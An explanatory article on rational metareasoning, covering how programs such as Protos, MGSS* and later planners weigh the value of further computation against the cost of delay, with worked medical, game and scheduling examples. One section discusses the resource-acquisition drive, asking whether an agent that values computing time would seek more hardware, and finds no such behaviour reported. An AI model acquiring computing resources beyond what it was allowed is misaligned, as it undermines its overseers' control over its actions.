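# Rational metareasoning: agents that model the cost of their own computation

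## What is rational metareasoning, and what question does it raise about resources?

Rational metareasoning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program applies decision theory to its own computation. At each point the program chooses which computation to carry out next, or whether to stop and act, by comparing how much a computation is likely to improve its decision with how much harm the delay is likely to do. Researchers began studying the subject seriously in the second half of the 1980s, when they were building programs that reasoned with probabilities and found that exact reasoning often took longer than the situation allowed. Some of them worked on medical problems, where the harm from a late answer is easy to see.

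*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes, for example, how Protos, a program from a Stanford research project, dealt with a patient whose blood pressure had suddenly fallen very low and whose heart was racing. Two conditions remained possible. Congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, calls for a diuretic to draw liquid out of the body. Hypovolemia, a loss of blood volume through bleeding or dehydration, calls for extra fluid. Either treatment can kill a patient who has the other condition. Protos computed the probability of heart failure with a belief network, a graph of medical propositions whose links carry conditional probabilities. The method produced an upper and a lower limit on the probability, and the longer it ran, the closer these limits came to the value a complete calculation would give.

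The patient's condition worsened during the delay. To measure the harm of waiting, the researchers relied on the judgement of an emergency physician, Rutledge himself. He considered a treatment that would cure the illness instantly but carry a probability p of immediate, painless death, and judged the p at which he would be indifferent between this gamble and ordinary treatment starting at time t. The later ordinary treatment starts, the larger the p he would accept, and the increase measures the harm of waiting in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death.

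They fitted curves to these answers. In the standard version of the heart case, the value of treating a patient who has heart failure shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.001t), with t in seconds. Protos computed for 115 seconds and then recommended treatment for heart failure. Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the patient's blood pressure, which steepened the decline to e^(−0.008t), and Protos stopped after 30 seconds with the same recommendation. The shorter run made sense because, at the steeper rate, the treatment would have lost about 60 per cent of its value after 115 seconds, compared with about 21 per cent after 30 seconds.

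### Expected utility and the two levels of reasoning

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for the decision-maker. The expected utility of a choice is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the notation of Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, a survey of the field,

EU(c) = Σ P(o | c) · U(o),

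where c is a choice and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. A rational agent, in this idealised model, makes the choice with the highest expected utility.

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, work through a second case from intensive care. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in respiratory failure or only mild distress, and her doctor must decide whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. Without a ventilator, respiratory failure brings a high risk of cardiac arrest. If she is put on one needlessly, she may be hard to wean from it, and a long hospital stay exposes her to pneumonia. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the utilities are 0.7 for respiratory failure with a ventilator, 0.1 for respiratory failure without one, 0.8 for mild distress with one and 1.0 for mild distress without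 one. If p is the probability of respiratory failure, using the ventilator has expected utility 0.7p + 0.8(1 − p), and not using it has 0.1p + 1.0(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.25, so the doctor should use the ventilator only if p is above 0.25.

If enough time passes that treating a real failure is worth only 0.5, the threshold rises to one third. The threshold therefore changes while a program is still calculating p, and the outcome for the patient gets worse. The time cost is the utility lost per unit of time that action is delayed.

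Object-level reasoning works on a problem in the world, such as the state of the woman's lungs. Metalevel reasoning chooses which object-level computations to perform, including how long to continue them. In Schut and Wooldridge's chess example, deciding which opening move to play is object-level reasoning, while deciding whether the opening move deserves any deliberation is metalevel reasoning. The computation menu is the set of computations the metalevel can choose from, including "stop". The menu was short in the cases above. Before each further slice of inference, Protos estimated the value of computation, which is the expected gain in decision quality from the slice minus the cost of performing it. When the estimate was no longer positive, Protos stopped and recommended a treatment.

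In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz had already set out the reasoning behind such a program, also using the example of a patient struggling for breath. He separated the value of an answer in itself from the disutility of the computing that produces it. Precision grows with time, while a discount factor for delay falls from one towards zero. The answer's value multiplied by the discount factor rises to a peak and then declines, so the best time to stop is at the peak. After that, the answer would keep getting more accurate but be worth less to the patient. With a steeper discount, a method that gives a rough answer early can be better than one that ends up more precise, and in an extreme emergency a stored default rule can be better than both. Horvitz drew these curves as illustrations, not from measurements.

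### From Simon and Good to the programs of the 1980s

The idea that a theory of rational choice should allow for limited thinking power goes back to Herbert Simon, who criticised the "economic man" of economic theory in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his 1955 statement of the task, which was to replace this figure with a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacities that organisms really have. His best-known proposal was satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level in advance and takes the first option it finds that meets it. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian grant that satisficing describes many real decision-makers but find in it no general prescription for designing a limited agent. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but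 they could not ask whether a quite different design would do better, because the theory kept the design fixed.

The statistician I. J. Good brought deliberation costs into decision theory by distinguishing two types of rationality. Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory and ignores these costs. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type I program would finish its calculation about the woman's breathing however long it took, while a type II program would weigh the benefit of calculating further against the delay. Later writers usually cite a 1971 paper for the distinction, though Horvitz and colleagues trace it to an article Good published in 1952. They also credit him with applying the idea to the control of game-playing search in 1968.

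Artificial intelligence had programs with a metalevel before it had programs that weighed the value of their own computing time. One was TEIRESIAS, which ran on top of MYCIN, a rule-based adviser on infectious diseases. MYCIN could not take time into account. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify a specimen, MYCIN could not decide before then, whereas a physician must often act on the first signs of bacterial growth. According to Schut and Wooldridge, TEIRESIAS rated MYCIN's rules, chose which to apply next, and could tell the physician why MYCIN was waiting, but it did not model what a step of computation would achieve.

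Gregory Cooper's proof that inference in belief networks is NP-hard pushed researchers to go further. It meant that, in the worst case, running time should be expected to grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so a cleverer exact algorithm was unlikely to be fast enough for every important case. Horvitz concluded that under time pressure an approximation may have a higher expected value than the complete analysis, even by the standards of probability theory. At about the same time, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy were studying anytime algorithms, which can be stopped at any moment and give better answers the longer they run. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how a program could estimate the effect of individual computations on its choice of action. By 1989 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence was holding a symposium on limited rationality.

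### Four notions of rationality

Because many researchers claimed to build "rational" agents, the meaning of the word mattered. Russell and Subramanian distinguish four notions of rationality, and chess illustrates the differences well.

The classical ideal in economics and philosophy is a perfectly rational agent, which acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility given the information it has received. But computing the best action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A perfectly rational chess player, for example, would need its best reply ready the moment its opponent moved.

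Calculative rationality is the weaker property of eventually returning the choice that would have been right when deliberation began. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long. (The universe is around 10^16 minutes old.) Russell and Subramanian argued that artificial intelligence had taken this property as its theoretical goal and that, as a result, people who built working systems often ignored the theory and proceeded by trial and error.

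Metalevel rationality is an interpretation of Good's type II rationality. For each decision, a metalevel-rational agent carries out the best possible combination of computations followed by an action. In chess with a time limit for each move, it would examine the sequence of positions that leads to the best move, out of all the sequences it could examine in time. But choosing those positions is itself a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move. Good proposed a metalevel procedure for chess that was simple and nearly practical but far from optimal. Once we account for the metalevel's own computation, it is hard to say what the ideal would be for a single decision taken in isolation.

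Bounded optimality avoids this difficulty by assessing whole programs. A program is bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any other program that the same machine could run in the same task environment. For example, the bounded-optimal chess program for a given computer and clock is the one that plays best on them, whether it uses a lot of computation to choose its computations or none at all.

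Protos approximated metalevel rationality by looking only one step ahead and counting the small amount of time its own estimate took. Horvitz and Rutledge found cases in which the estimate favoured one more step several times in a row while the patient's expected utility kept falling, so they began to experiment with looking further ahead. More recently, Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) applied these distinctions in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* to software that searches for a good way to train a model on a given dataset. The object level trains a model, and the metalevel decides which training procedure to try next before time runs out. Their impression is that existing tools do not do this in a provably optimal way, partly because their designers have not explicitly seen the task in these terms.

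### The question about resources

Compute self-knowledge is an agent's information about its own running times, answer quality and cost of delay. Protos had rather detailed information of this kind. When Horvitz and colleagues measured its inference method on a computer with a 17 MHz processor, they found that in a typical case the gap between the upper and lower limits halved about every 36 seconds. The metalevel could use such measurements, together with the physician's curves, to estimate how quickly its answers improved and the cost of each additional second.

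An agent with this information seems to have a reason to want a faster machine. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom popularized the argument that a capable system will have reason to gather resources, including computing power, because they help with almost any final goal. This tendency is called a resource-acquisition drive. The numbers in the heart case seem to fit the argument. If a processor twice as fast had brought the analysis of the low-pressure patient to the same point in 15 seconds instead of 30, then at the decay rate Protos was using, the treatment would have kept about 89 per cent of its value instead of 79. Horvitz listed a processor's clock rate among the resources that one might extend by spending money, although he then discussed only how to allocate time on a system already built.

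Yet in published accounts, Protos tended to compute less. It stopped after 20 seconds in one respiratory case and after 40 in a less urgent version of it, and Horvitz and Rutledge remark that in many cases it was best to act after only a small fraction of the full analysis. They report no sign that the program sought a faster processor or more memory, and the other researchers discussed above report no such behavior in their own systems. This is fairly weak evidence, because the Protos experiments examined when the program stopped and what it then recommended. If the program had a tendency to seek resources but no way to act on it, those results would not have shown it.

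It also matters what "drive" means here, since people use the word for at least three things.

- An incentive in the objective exists when the agent's utility function gives a higher expected utility to the same agent with more computing power. One finds it by studying the objective, and it can be there even if nothing in the program refers to hardware.
- A plan in the program exists when the program represents getting more computing power as something it could do, estimates what that would be worth, and selects it. To find a plan one has to inspect the code or the program's internal states.
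- Observed behaviour is what the running system does. A system shows the drive in this sense if it takes steps that leave it with more computing power.

Any of these can occur without the others. A program with a memory leak takes up more and more memory, although it has no objective that rewards memory and no plan to get any. A program might also calculate that a faster processor was worth its price but have no way to order one. The arithmetic about the heart patient concerns only the incentive, and Protos seems to have had something to gain from a faster machine. The published descriptions of Protos mention no plan or attempt to get one.

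## How does an agent decide whether one more computation is worth its cost?

To decide whether to run another slice of inference, Protos had to express its benefit and the harm of the delay in the same units. It also had to predict what the computation would achieve before running it.

### The gain from computing and the price of delay

Horvitz divided the value of computing into two parts. The object-related value is the value of the best action available to the agent on its current information. The inference-related value is the value of the computing itself, which reflects delay and also the disadvantage to a physician who cannot follow the reasoning behind a machine's recommendation. Together they make up the comprehensive value, and a computation is worth performing if the agent expects it to raise that value.

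Russell and Wefald gave the idea the form that most later work uses. In their 1991 definition, as Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) restate it in *Learning to select computations*, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in decision quality from performing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the computations performed. If the agent will act straight after the computation, the definition reduces to

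VOC₁(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c).

Here b stands for the agent's current beliefs and b′ for its beliefs after computation c. U(b) is the expected utility of the action that looks best under b. The agent does not know which b′ it will reach, so E is the expectation over the possible results.

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A is worth 0.5 for certain. Action B is worth 0.8 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. An agent that had to act at once would choose A and expect 0.5. Suppose also that a one-second computation would reveal what B is worth. With probability 0.4 the agent would find 0.8 and switch to B, and with probability 0.6 it would find 0.2 and stay with A. Its expected utility would be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62. The computation therefore adds 0.12, so it is worth running if a second of delay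 reduces utility by less than that. If the delay reduces utility by 0.05, the net value of the computation is 0.07. If the delay reduces utility by 0.15, the net value is −0.03, and the agent should take A immediately.

The agent gains only when it switches to B. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a student's summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, lists two situations in which a computation is pointless: the time it takes outweighs the gain, or its result could not make a difference. If B could be worth at most 0.45, even a computation about B that took no time would be useless, because the agent would choose A whatever the result.

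An unreliable computation is worth less than a reliable one, and a check that is right only half the time adds nothing. If the one-second check on B gives the right verdict only four times in five, a favourable verdict has probability 0.44 and raises B's expected utility to about 0.64. Averaged over both verdicts, the agent's expected utility is 0.56, so the gain from checking falls from 0.12 to 0.06.

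Subtracting a cost from a gain assumes that a second of delay costs the same whatever the agent finds and then does. Economists and computer scientists call such a time cost separable. Horvitz and colleagues subtracted only where the two parts of the utility combine by addition, and Horvitz had already noted in 1987 that the parts may depend on each other. They often do in medicine. In the ventilator case, delay harms the woman if her lungs are failing and does little harm if they are not, so Horvitz and colleagues let only the value of treating a real failure decline with time.

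Treating the cost of delay as a fixed amount can make an agent overestimate the gain from computing. Suppose the agent expects a value of 0.5 if it acts now and 0.62 if it computes for a second first, but that second of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 10 per cent. Computing then yields 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.558, a net gain of 0.058. If the agent instead subtracted a fixed cost of 0.05, which is 10 per cent of the value it expects now, it would estimate a gain of 0.07, because it would overlook that delay also reduces the value added by computing. A separable cost like this is still convenient because the agent can calculate the gain from a computation without considering time.

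### How Protos made its estimate

In the ventilator case, Horvitz and colleagues treated p, the probability of respiratory failure, as equally likely to take any value between Protos's lower and upper limits, because the program had no information favouring any one of them. With the invented utilities used earlier, the doctor should ventilate if p is above 0.25.

Suppose the limits on p are 0.1 and 0.5. At their midpoint, 0.3, ventilating has an expected utility of 0.77, against 0.73 for not ventilating. But a complete calculation would find p below 0.25 in three cases out of eight, and the woman would then do better without the ventilator. Averaged over all possible values of p, the complete calculation would raise expected utility by 0.0225. Horvitz and colleagues named this quantity the expected value of perfect computation. It is an upper bound on the value of further computation, since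 partial inference about p cannot be worth more than an instant and complete answer.

Protos could only narrow the limits step by step, and it typically took 36 seconds to halve the gap between them. After another 36 seconds, the limits would be 0.2 apart and lie somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, so their midpoint would fall between 0.2 and 0.4. The recommendation would change only if the midpoint fell below 0.25. That happens in a quarter of the cases, and the midpoint would then be only slightly below 0.25, so the expected gain is 0.005. The extra 36 seconds would be justified only if the delay cost less than this.

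If the limits on p were 0.3 and 0.5 instead, a ventilator would be the right choice for every value between them. More inference would make the estimate of p more precise but wouldn't change the decision, so Protos should stop.

The program Protos could act long before its calculation was complete, because it could stop once the limits on its answer lay to one side of the decision threshold. Its medical network, ALARM, had 37 nodes and many loops, which make exact inference slow. Horvitz and colleagues removed the loops by fixing the values of five nodes, which left 144 loop-free versions of the network to solve, one for each combination of values. Protos solved the most probable combinations first, and the unsolved ones determined how far the answer could still move. At about 12 seconds each, the whole set would have taken nearly half an hour. In sample cases, the limits moved to one side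 of the threshold well before that, and the method delivered much of the value of the complete answer early. Horvitz and colleagues described this work as preliminary. They measured the speed of convergence mainly by giving the network a single piece of evidence at a time, whereas a patient in intensive care produces many.

### Where looking one step ahead goes wrong

The estimate for the next 36 seconds assumes that the program will act afterwards. Russell and Wefald named this the single-step assumption, and later writers call an agent that relies on it myopic. It makes the value of computation much easier to calculate, but it can mislead the agent even in tiny problems.

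Suppose action A is worth 0.6, and action B is worth 1 if it passes two independent checks, each with probability 0.5, and 0 otherwise. B's expected utility is 0.25, so the agent initially prefers A. Each check costs 0.03. If the first check fails, B is worthless. If it passes, B's expected utility rises to 0.5, which is still below 0.6. The agent keeps A either way, so the single-step value of the first check is 0 − 0.03 = −0.03, and a myopic agent stops without computing.

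An agent that plans for both checks does better. It runs the first check, which fails half the time, and takes A if it fails. If the first check passes, the agent runs the second, which also passes half the time. It then takes B, worth 1, if the second check passes, and A if it fails. Its expected utility before costs is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.7. It runs 1.5 checks on average, which cost 0.045, so the plan's net value over taking A immediately is 0.7 − 0.045 − 0.6 = 0.055.

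Something similar happens in a more practical setting that Callaway and colleagues use, in which an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits costs 20. Before any simulation, each city has a one-in-ten chance of serious damage, so staying has an expected cost of 2 and the manager should evacuate. In this model, one simulation with a reassuring result lowers the chance to one in twenty. Staying then has an expected cost of 1, the same as evacuating, so a single simulation gains nothing. A second reassuring result lowers the chance to one in thirty and the expected cost of staying to 0.67. Before any simulation, running two has an expected gain of about 0.29, but a manager who valued simulations one at a time would never run the first.

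In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) call the assumption untenable in general, but they use it in MGSS*, a program that plays the board game Othello. At each step of look-ahead, MGSS* estimates how much examining one more position could improve its choice of move, and takes the step with the highest estimated utility. They also proved theorems that let it identify useful steps with little computation. They matched it against alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, which looks ahead to a given depth and skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. MGSS* won soundly and examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to judge positions, so the advantage must have come from the choice of which positions to examine. However, the position count leaves out the time spent making that choice, so it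 does not measure all the computation used.

Their book extended the approach from games to problem-solving search. According to another student summary, *Application to Problem-Solving Search* (Prasangsit, 1999), the book started from RTA*, Richard Korf's algorithm for agents that must move before they have found a complete route to their goal. For these agents, the metalevel question is how far to look ahead before committing to the next move.

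The single-step assumption can make an agent stop computing too early, but never too late. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved that whenever a myopic agent would compute, an optimal agent would too. They also proved that if the myopic agent would stop now and in every situation it could reach by computing further, then stopping now is optimal. The example with two checks doesn't meet this condition, because a myopic agent that had passed the first check would run the second.

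Hay and colleagues assume that the one-step estimate is correct, so their theorem does not conflict with what Horvitz and Rutledge saw in Protos, which sometimes favoured one more step several times in a row while the patient's expected utility fell. Protos predicted its future limits from a simplified model, so its estimates could err in either direction.

### The metalevel decision problem

To find the best policy, an agent has to treat the whole course of its deliberation as one problem with many steps. Hay and colleagues express it as a Markov decision process, the standard model for a series of decisions with uncertain results. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each transition. At the metalevel these have the following meaning:

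- A state is a belief state, which consists of the results of all computations so far.
- The actions are the entries on the computation menu.
- The transition probabilities are the agent's own probabilities for the result of each computation.
- Each computation has a reward of −c, its cost. On stopping, the agent receives the expected utility of the action that then looks best.

The value of a policy is therefore the expected utility of the final choice minus c times the expected number of computations. When the problem is small, one can solve it by working backwards from the end. For the two checks at 0.03 each, this gives:

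| Belief state | Value of stopping | Value of another check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing checked | 0.60 | 0.655 | Check |
| First check passed | 0.60 | 0.77 | Check |
| First check failed | 0.60 | 0.57 | Stop, take A |
| Both passed | 1.00 | none left | Stop, take B |
| First passed, second failed | 0.60 | none left | Stop, take A |

The 0.655 in the top row already contains the 0.77 from the row below, and this is what the myopic agent leaves out.

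Hay and colleagues used the framework to show that an optimal agent performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c. In the example, this bound is 0.1 / 0.03, or a little over three checks, while the actual average is one and a half. They also found a fixed limit for one common kind of problem. Suppose an agent must choose between an option with a known success rate and one whose success rate could be anything, and it can simulate the second option as often as it likes. An optimal agent runs at most 247 simulations if each costs 0.001, and at most 22 if each costs 0.01.

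An optimal agent does not always have an upper limit on how much it computes. Hay and colleagues describe an agent that must decide whether an option succeeds with probability 1/3 or 2/3, when the alternative succeeds half the time. Only the difference between the numbers of simulated successes and failures matters, and if the cost of computation is low enough, the agent should continue as long as that difference is at most one. If successes and failures keep cancelling out, the agent can therefore compute for any length of time, and the total cost can exceed what the decision was worth. Continuing is still rational, because the agent cannot recover past costs, and each time the difference returns to zero it faces the same choice as at the start. The agent eventually stops with probability one.

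They also found that an agent cannot assess a computation by looking only at the option it concerns, because the values of other options can change which computation should come first. In their example, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, a second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and a third has a fixed value. Looking up either uncertain option costs 0.2. If the third option is worth 0, the agent should look up the first option first, which has an expected net gain of 0.05, compared with about 0.01 for starting with the second. If the third option is worth 0.9, the agent should start with the second option, which has an expected net gain of about 0.18, compared with about 0.11 for starting with the first.

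The most successful game programs of the time ran thousands of simulated games and chose each one with UCT, a rule adapted from the mathematics of slot machines, or "bandits". A gambler pays for every bad pull, so a bandit rule avoids options that look poor. But a simulated loss takes no more computing time than a simulated win, and simulating a poor-looking move a few more times may improve the final choice. Bandit rules also don't specify when to stop, because their theory assumes an endless series of pulls.

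Hay and colleagues tried two replacements. The first, a "blinkered" policy, can plan any number of computations ahead as long as they all concern the same option. It would solve the example with two checks, since both concern B. In tests with 25 options and a wide range of costs, it clearly beat the other policies, including the myopic one, which soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. For the board game Go, they used a cruder rule based on an upper limit on the value of further simulations. They built it into Pachi, a strong Go program. When the estimated value of every further simulation fell below a threshold, the program moved and saved its unused simulations for later moves. For each setting, it played 1,000 games on a 9 × 9 board against a version that used UCT.

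With 10,000 simulations a move, the new version won 64 per cent of the games. Chance would rarely move the result of 1,000 games between equally strong programs more than about 3 percentage points from 50. The threshold was the best of several tried in the same matches, which probably inflates the figure a little. The matches left out Pachi's more advanced features, which would have obscured the comparison, so the result is about the control of search, not the strongest Go program of 2012.

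### Planning while the world moves

In the problems so far, the world stays the same while the agent computes, and a fixed cost represents the delay. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studies agents whose situation changes as they think, such as a drone that drifts in the wind or a Mars rover in the path of a sandstorm. At each step the agent either follows its current plan or does nothing and thinks, and its position may change while it thinks. The state of the metalevel problem therefore combines the agent's position in the world with the internal state of its planning program. The value of thinking is the expected cost of following the current plan minus the expected cost of thinking first.

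They proved that the optimal balance is at most polynomially harder to calculate than the original plan. But to calculate it, the agent might have to run its planner to the end, leaving no decision to make about whether to plan, so they returned to the single-step assumption. Their agent plans with BRTDP, an anytime algorithm that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the cost of reaching the goal through each possible move, and chooses the move with the smallest upper bound. To estimate the effect of another round of planning, the agent assumes that the upper bounds will fall by some fraction of the amount they fell in the last round, with every fraction between zero and one equally likely.

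For example, suppose the upper limit on the cost of going north is 100 and fell by 2 in the last round of computation, while the limit for going east is 104 and fell by 10. If the next round lowers each limit by more than half as much as the last one did, east will have the lower limit. Another round reduces the expected cost from 99 to 98, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.

Lin and colleagues tested the method in 100-by-100 grid worlds where winds push the agent around, running each agent 1,000 times in each world. The ratio of the crude starting policy's cost to the best possible policy's cost indicates how much the agent could improve.

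| Grid world | Cost of the starting policy | Cost of the best policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking leaves the agent in place (cost of thinking varied) | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Thinking leaves the agent in place (cost of acting varied) | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Thinking and acting are very costly at the start | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the thinking agent, usually away from the goal | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
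| The same, with a helpful wind along the northern edge | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

The method was compared with two simple rules, one that thinks for a fixed number of rounds and then acts, and one that thinks at each step with a fixed probability. When the agent stayed in place while thinking, the method beat the best-tuned version of both rules at every cost tested. When thinking at the starting position had a high cost, the agent did the minimum there, moved away and planned elsewhere.

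The method did much worse in the first world with drift. Thinking for one to three rounds and then acting was close to optimal there, but the method sometimes kept thinking. It had no estimate for a cell it had never planned from, so by design it thought for at least one round on arrival. Meanwhile the wind pushed the agent into another unfamiliar cell, where the same thing happened. The results were much better with a helpful wind along the northern edge, which let a wandering agent recover.

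Lin and colleagues tried to remedy the single-step assumption by looking further ahead, but performance got worse because errors in predicting one round of planning accumulated over several. Their agent re-estimated the value of thinking at every step, so if it underestimated that value once, it could still decide to think later. Re-estimation may also explain why the assumption worked so well for Russell and Wefald in Othello.

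### Learning the value of computation

If the exact value is too expensive to calculate and a one-step estimate is often too low, an agent might learn a correction from experience. Callaway and colleagues developed a method of this kind, Bayesian metalevel policy search. It rests on the observation that the gain from a computation, if the agent continues in the best way, lies between two quantities that are much easier to calculate. The lower one is the myopic gain, which assumes that the agent acts straight afterwards. The upper one is the value of perfect information. The method estimates the value of a computation c as

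w₁ · (myopic gain) + w₂ · (value of perfect information) + w₃ · (value of perfect information on what c bears on) − w₄ · cost(c).

The first three weights lie between zero and one and add up to one. The weight on cost, w₄, is at least one, and it can be larger because the first computation may lead to others, whose cost also counts. In the example with two checks, the myopic gain is 0 and perfect information is worth 0.1. If all the weight falls on perfect information and w₄ is 1.5, the average number of checks, the estimate is 0.1 − 1.5 × 0.03 = 0.055, which is exact. The method finds good weights by trying combinations on practice problems. It chooses which combination to try next with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical technique for finding the best setting in few trials.

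The first test of the learned policy was a yes-or-no prediction. The agent earned 1 for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one, and it could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence first. This problem is small enough to solve exactly, which gives an optimal policy for comparison. The learned policy scored at most 5.19 per cent less than the optimal one, and this largest gap occurred when the cost of evidence was lowest. It beat the myopic policy by 6.78 to 35.8 per cent at every cost where more than one piece of evidence was worth gathering.

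Fitting the weights directly to the exact values gave perfect information a weight of 0.76, the myopic gain 0.46 and cost 4.5 when each piece of evidence cost 0.001. When each piece cost 0.1, the myopic gain and cost each had a weight of 1, and perfect information had a weight of 0. So the single-step assumption is accurate when computation is costly, because the agent would not take a second step anyway.

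They then set the agent the problem of Hay and colleagues, with two to five options and costs per simulation from 0.0001 to 0.1. These are the average scores, after the cost of computing:

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.6596 |
| Blinkered | 0.6559 |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.6535 |
| Myopic | 0.60 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 |
| Always compute as much as possible | 0.20 |

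The deep Q-network is a general-purpose learning method that trains a neural network to predict the value of each choice. It practised on more than 200,000 problems, over five times as many as the new method, and still did worse than the myopic policy. The blinkered policy did very slightly better than the learned one here, but it requires that each computation concern a single option. Planning a route violates this, since what the agent discovers about one place affects every route through it. On tree-shaped planning problems, the learned policy scored 0.392 per step, compared with 0.368 for an adapted version of the blinkered policy and 0.307 for the myopic one. For the two smallest tree sizes, where the optimum could be computed, the learned policy reached 98.4 per cent of it. Computing the optimum for larger trees would have taken more than six hours, so it is unknown how close the learned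 policy comes to it there.

Callaway and colleagues finally returned to the tornado problem, in which a manager had 24 hours and one supercomputer to run simulations for 10 or 30 cities. Each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next one took a few thousandths of a second, and even when the researchers allowed 3.6 seconds for it, the manager had time for at most one fewer simulation in the whole day. The learned policy produced better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities. Its advantage was larger with 30 cities than with 10, and greatest for simulations of intermediate length. But the scenario is hypothetical, and an equal division is an easy baseline to beat.

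Callaway and colleagues name two weaknesses of their method. The time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities in the agent's model. The agent must also start with an exact model of its own computing: the computations it can run, their costs and the probabilities of their results. The researchers supplied that model in all of these tests.

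## How does an agent share limited thinking time and decide when to stop?

The methods described so far mostly estimate the value of one computation at a time, for a single decision. An agent that has several decisions to prepare must also divide its time between them. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) illustrates this with a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects appear on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot must classify each one and press the button for the right bin before the object reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. But several objects may be on the belt at once, and the belt may speed up when production demands it.

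### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

An ordinary algorithm gives no answer until it has finished. If a robot's classifier needs four seconds and an object reaches the end of the conveyor belt in three, the robot can only fall back on a default reaction. Dean and Boddy coined the name "anytime algorithms" for procedures that can use whatever time is available. A scheduler can stop an anytime algorithm early, or suspend it and resume it later with almost no overhead, so it can switch between problems. Horvitz had arrived at essentially the same idea, which he called flexible computation.

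*Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, a conference tutorial (Greenwald and Zilberstein, 2003), gives the example of a travelling salesman who wants a short tour through a set of cities. The algorithm starts with any complete tour and replaces two links with two others whenever that shortens the tour. The tour is complete after every replacement, so the salesman can stop the program at any point and use the current tour.

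A scheduler needs an anytime algorithm's performance profile, a curve giving the expected quality of the answer as a function of running time. According to Greenwald and Zilberstein, a designer builds one by collecting representative problems, running the algorithm on each in small increments of time and recording the quality after every increment. Quality may mean the probability that the answer is correct, its distance from the exact answer, or its level of detail. The designer can store the averages in a table or fit a formula to them, such as 1 − e^(−αt), where α controls how quickly the curve rises. This formula has diminishing returns, so each further second adds less quality than the one before.

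An agent can easily calculate when to stop if it has a profile and a time cost. In one of the tutorial's examples, the quality after t units of time is 1 − e^(−0.2t), and each unit of time subtracts 0.02. The net value, 1 − e^(−0.2t) − 0.02t, is highest at about 11.5 units, where it is 0.67. Stopping after 5 units gives a net value of 0.53, and continuing for 30 gives 0.40, although the answer is nearly perfect by then.

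### Dividing time between problems with deadlines

Dean and Boddy called the problem of dividing thinking time "deliberation scheduling." In their example, a robot knows which objects are coming, when it must react to each, and the performance profile of the procedure that decides each reaction. It must divide the time of its single processor among these decisions to maximize the total value of its reactions.

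The shape of the profiles determines how hard the scheduling is. If every procedure delivers its whole value at once after a fixed running time, the robot must choose which procedures to complete, much like packing a bag with items of different weights. If every profile is a straight line, the robot should always work on the steepest one. With diminishing returns, it should give each small slice of time to the problem that currently gains the most from it. If one problem's value were rising faster than another's, moving a slice from the slower one to the faster one would raise the total. At the best split, the rates must therefore be equal among the problems that get any time.

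Suppose a bolt and a gear are on the belt, and the robot has 3 seconds before it must react to both. After t seconds of analysis, its expected value from the bolt is 1 − e^(−t), and from the gear it is 2(1 − e^(−t)), because sorting the gear correctly matters twice as much. After t₁ seconds on the bolt and t₂ on the gear, these values are rising at e^(−t₁) and 2e^(−t₂) per second. The total is highest when the two rates are equal, which happens when t₂ is longer than t₁ by ln 2, or about 0.69 seconds. The robot should therefore spend about 1.15 seconds on the bolt and 1.85 on the gear. This split is worth 2.369, compared with 2.331 for equal shares.

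At the best split, both values are rising at about 0.316 per second. This rate is the marginal value of compute, the expected utility that one more unit of computing time or speed would add. The scheduler had to find it in order to find the split. The rate falls as more time is added, so a whole extra second, divided in the best way, would add only about 0.248. The table shows how the rate falls for the same two objects.

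| Seconds available | Time on the bolt | Time on the gear | Total value | Rate of gain from further time, per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.284 | 0.858 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 1.959 | 0.520 |
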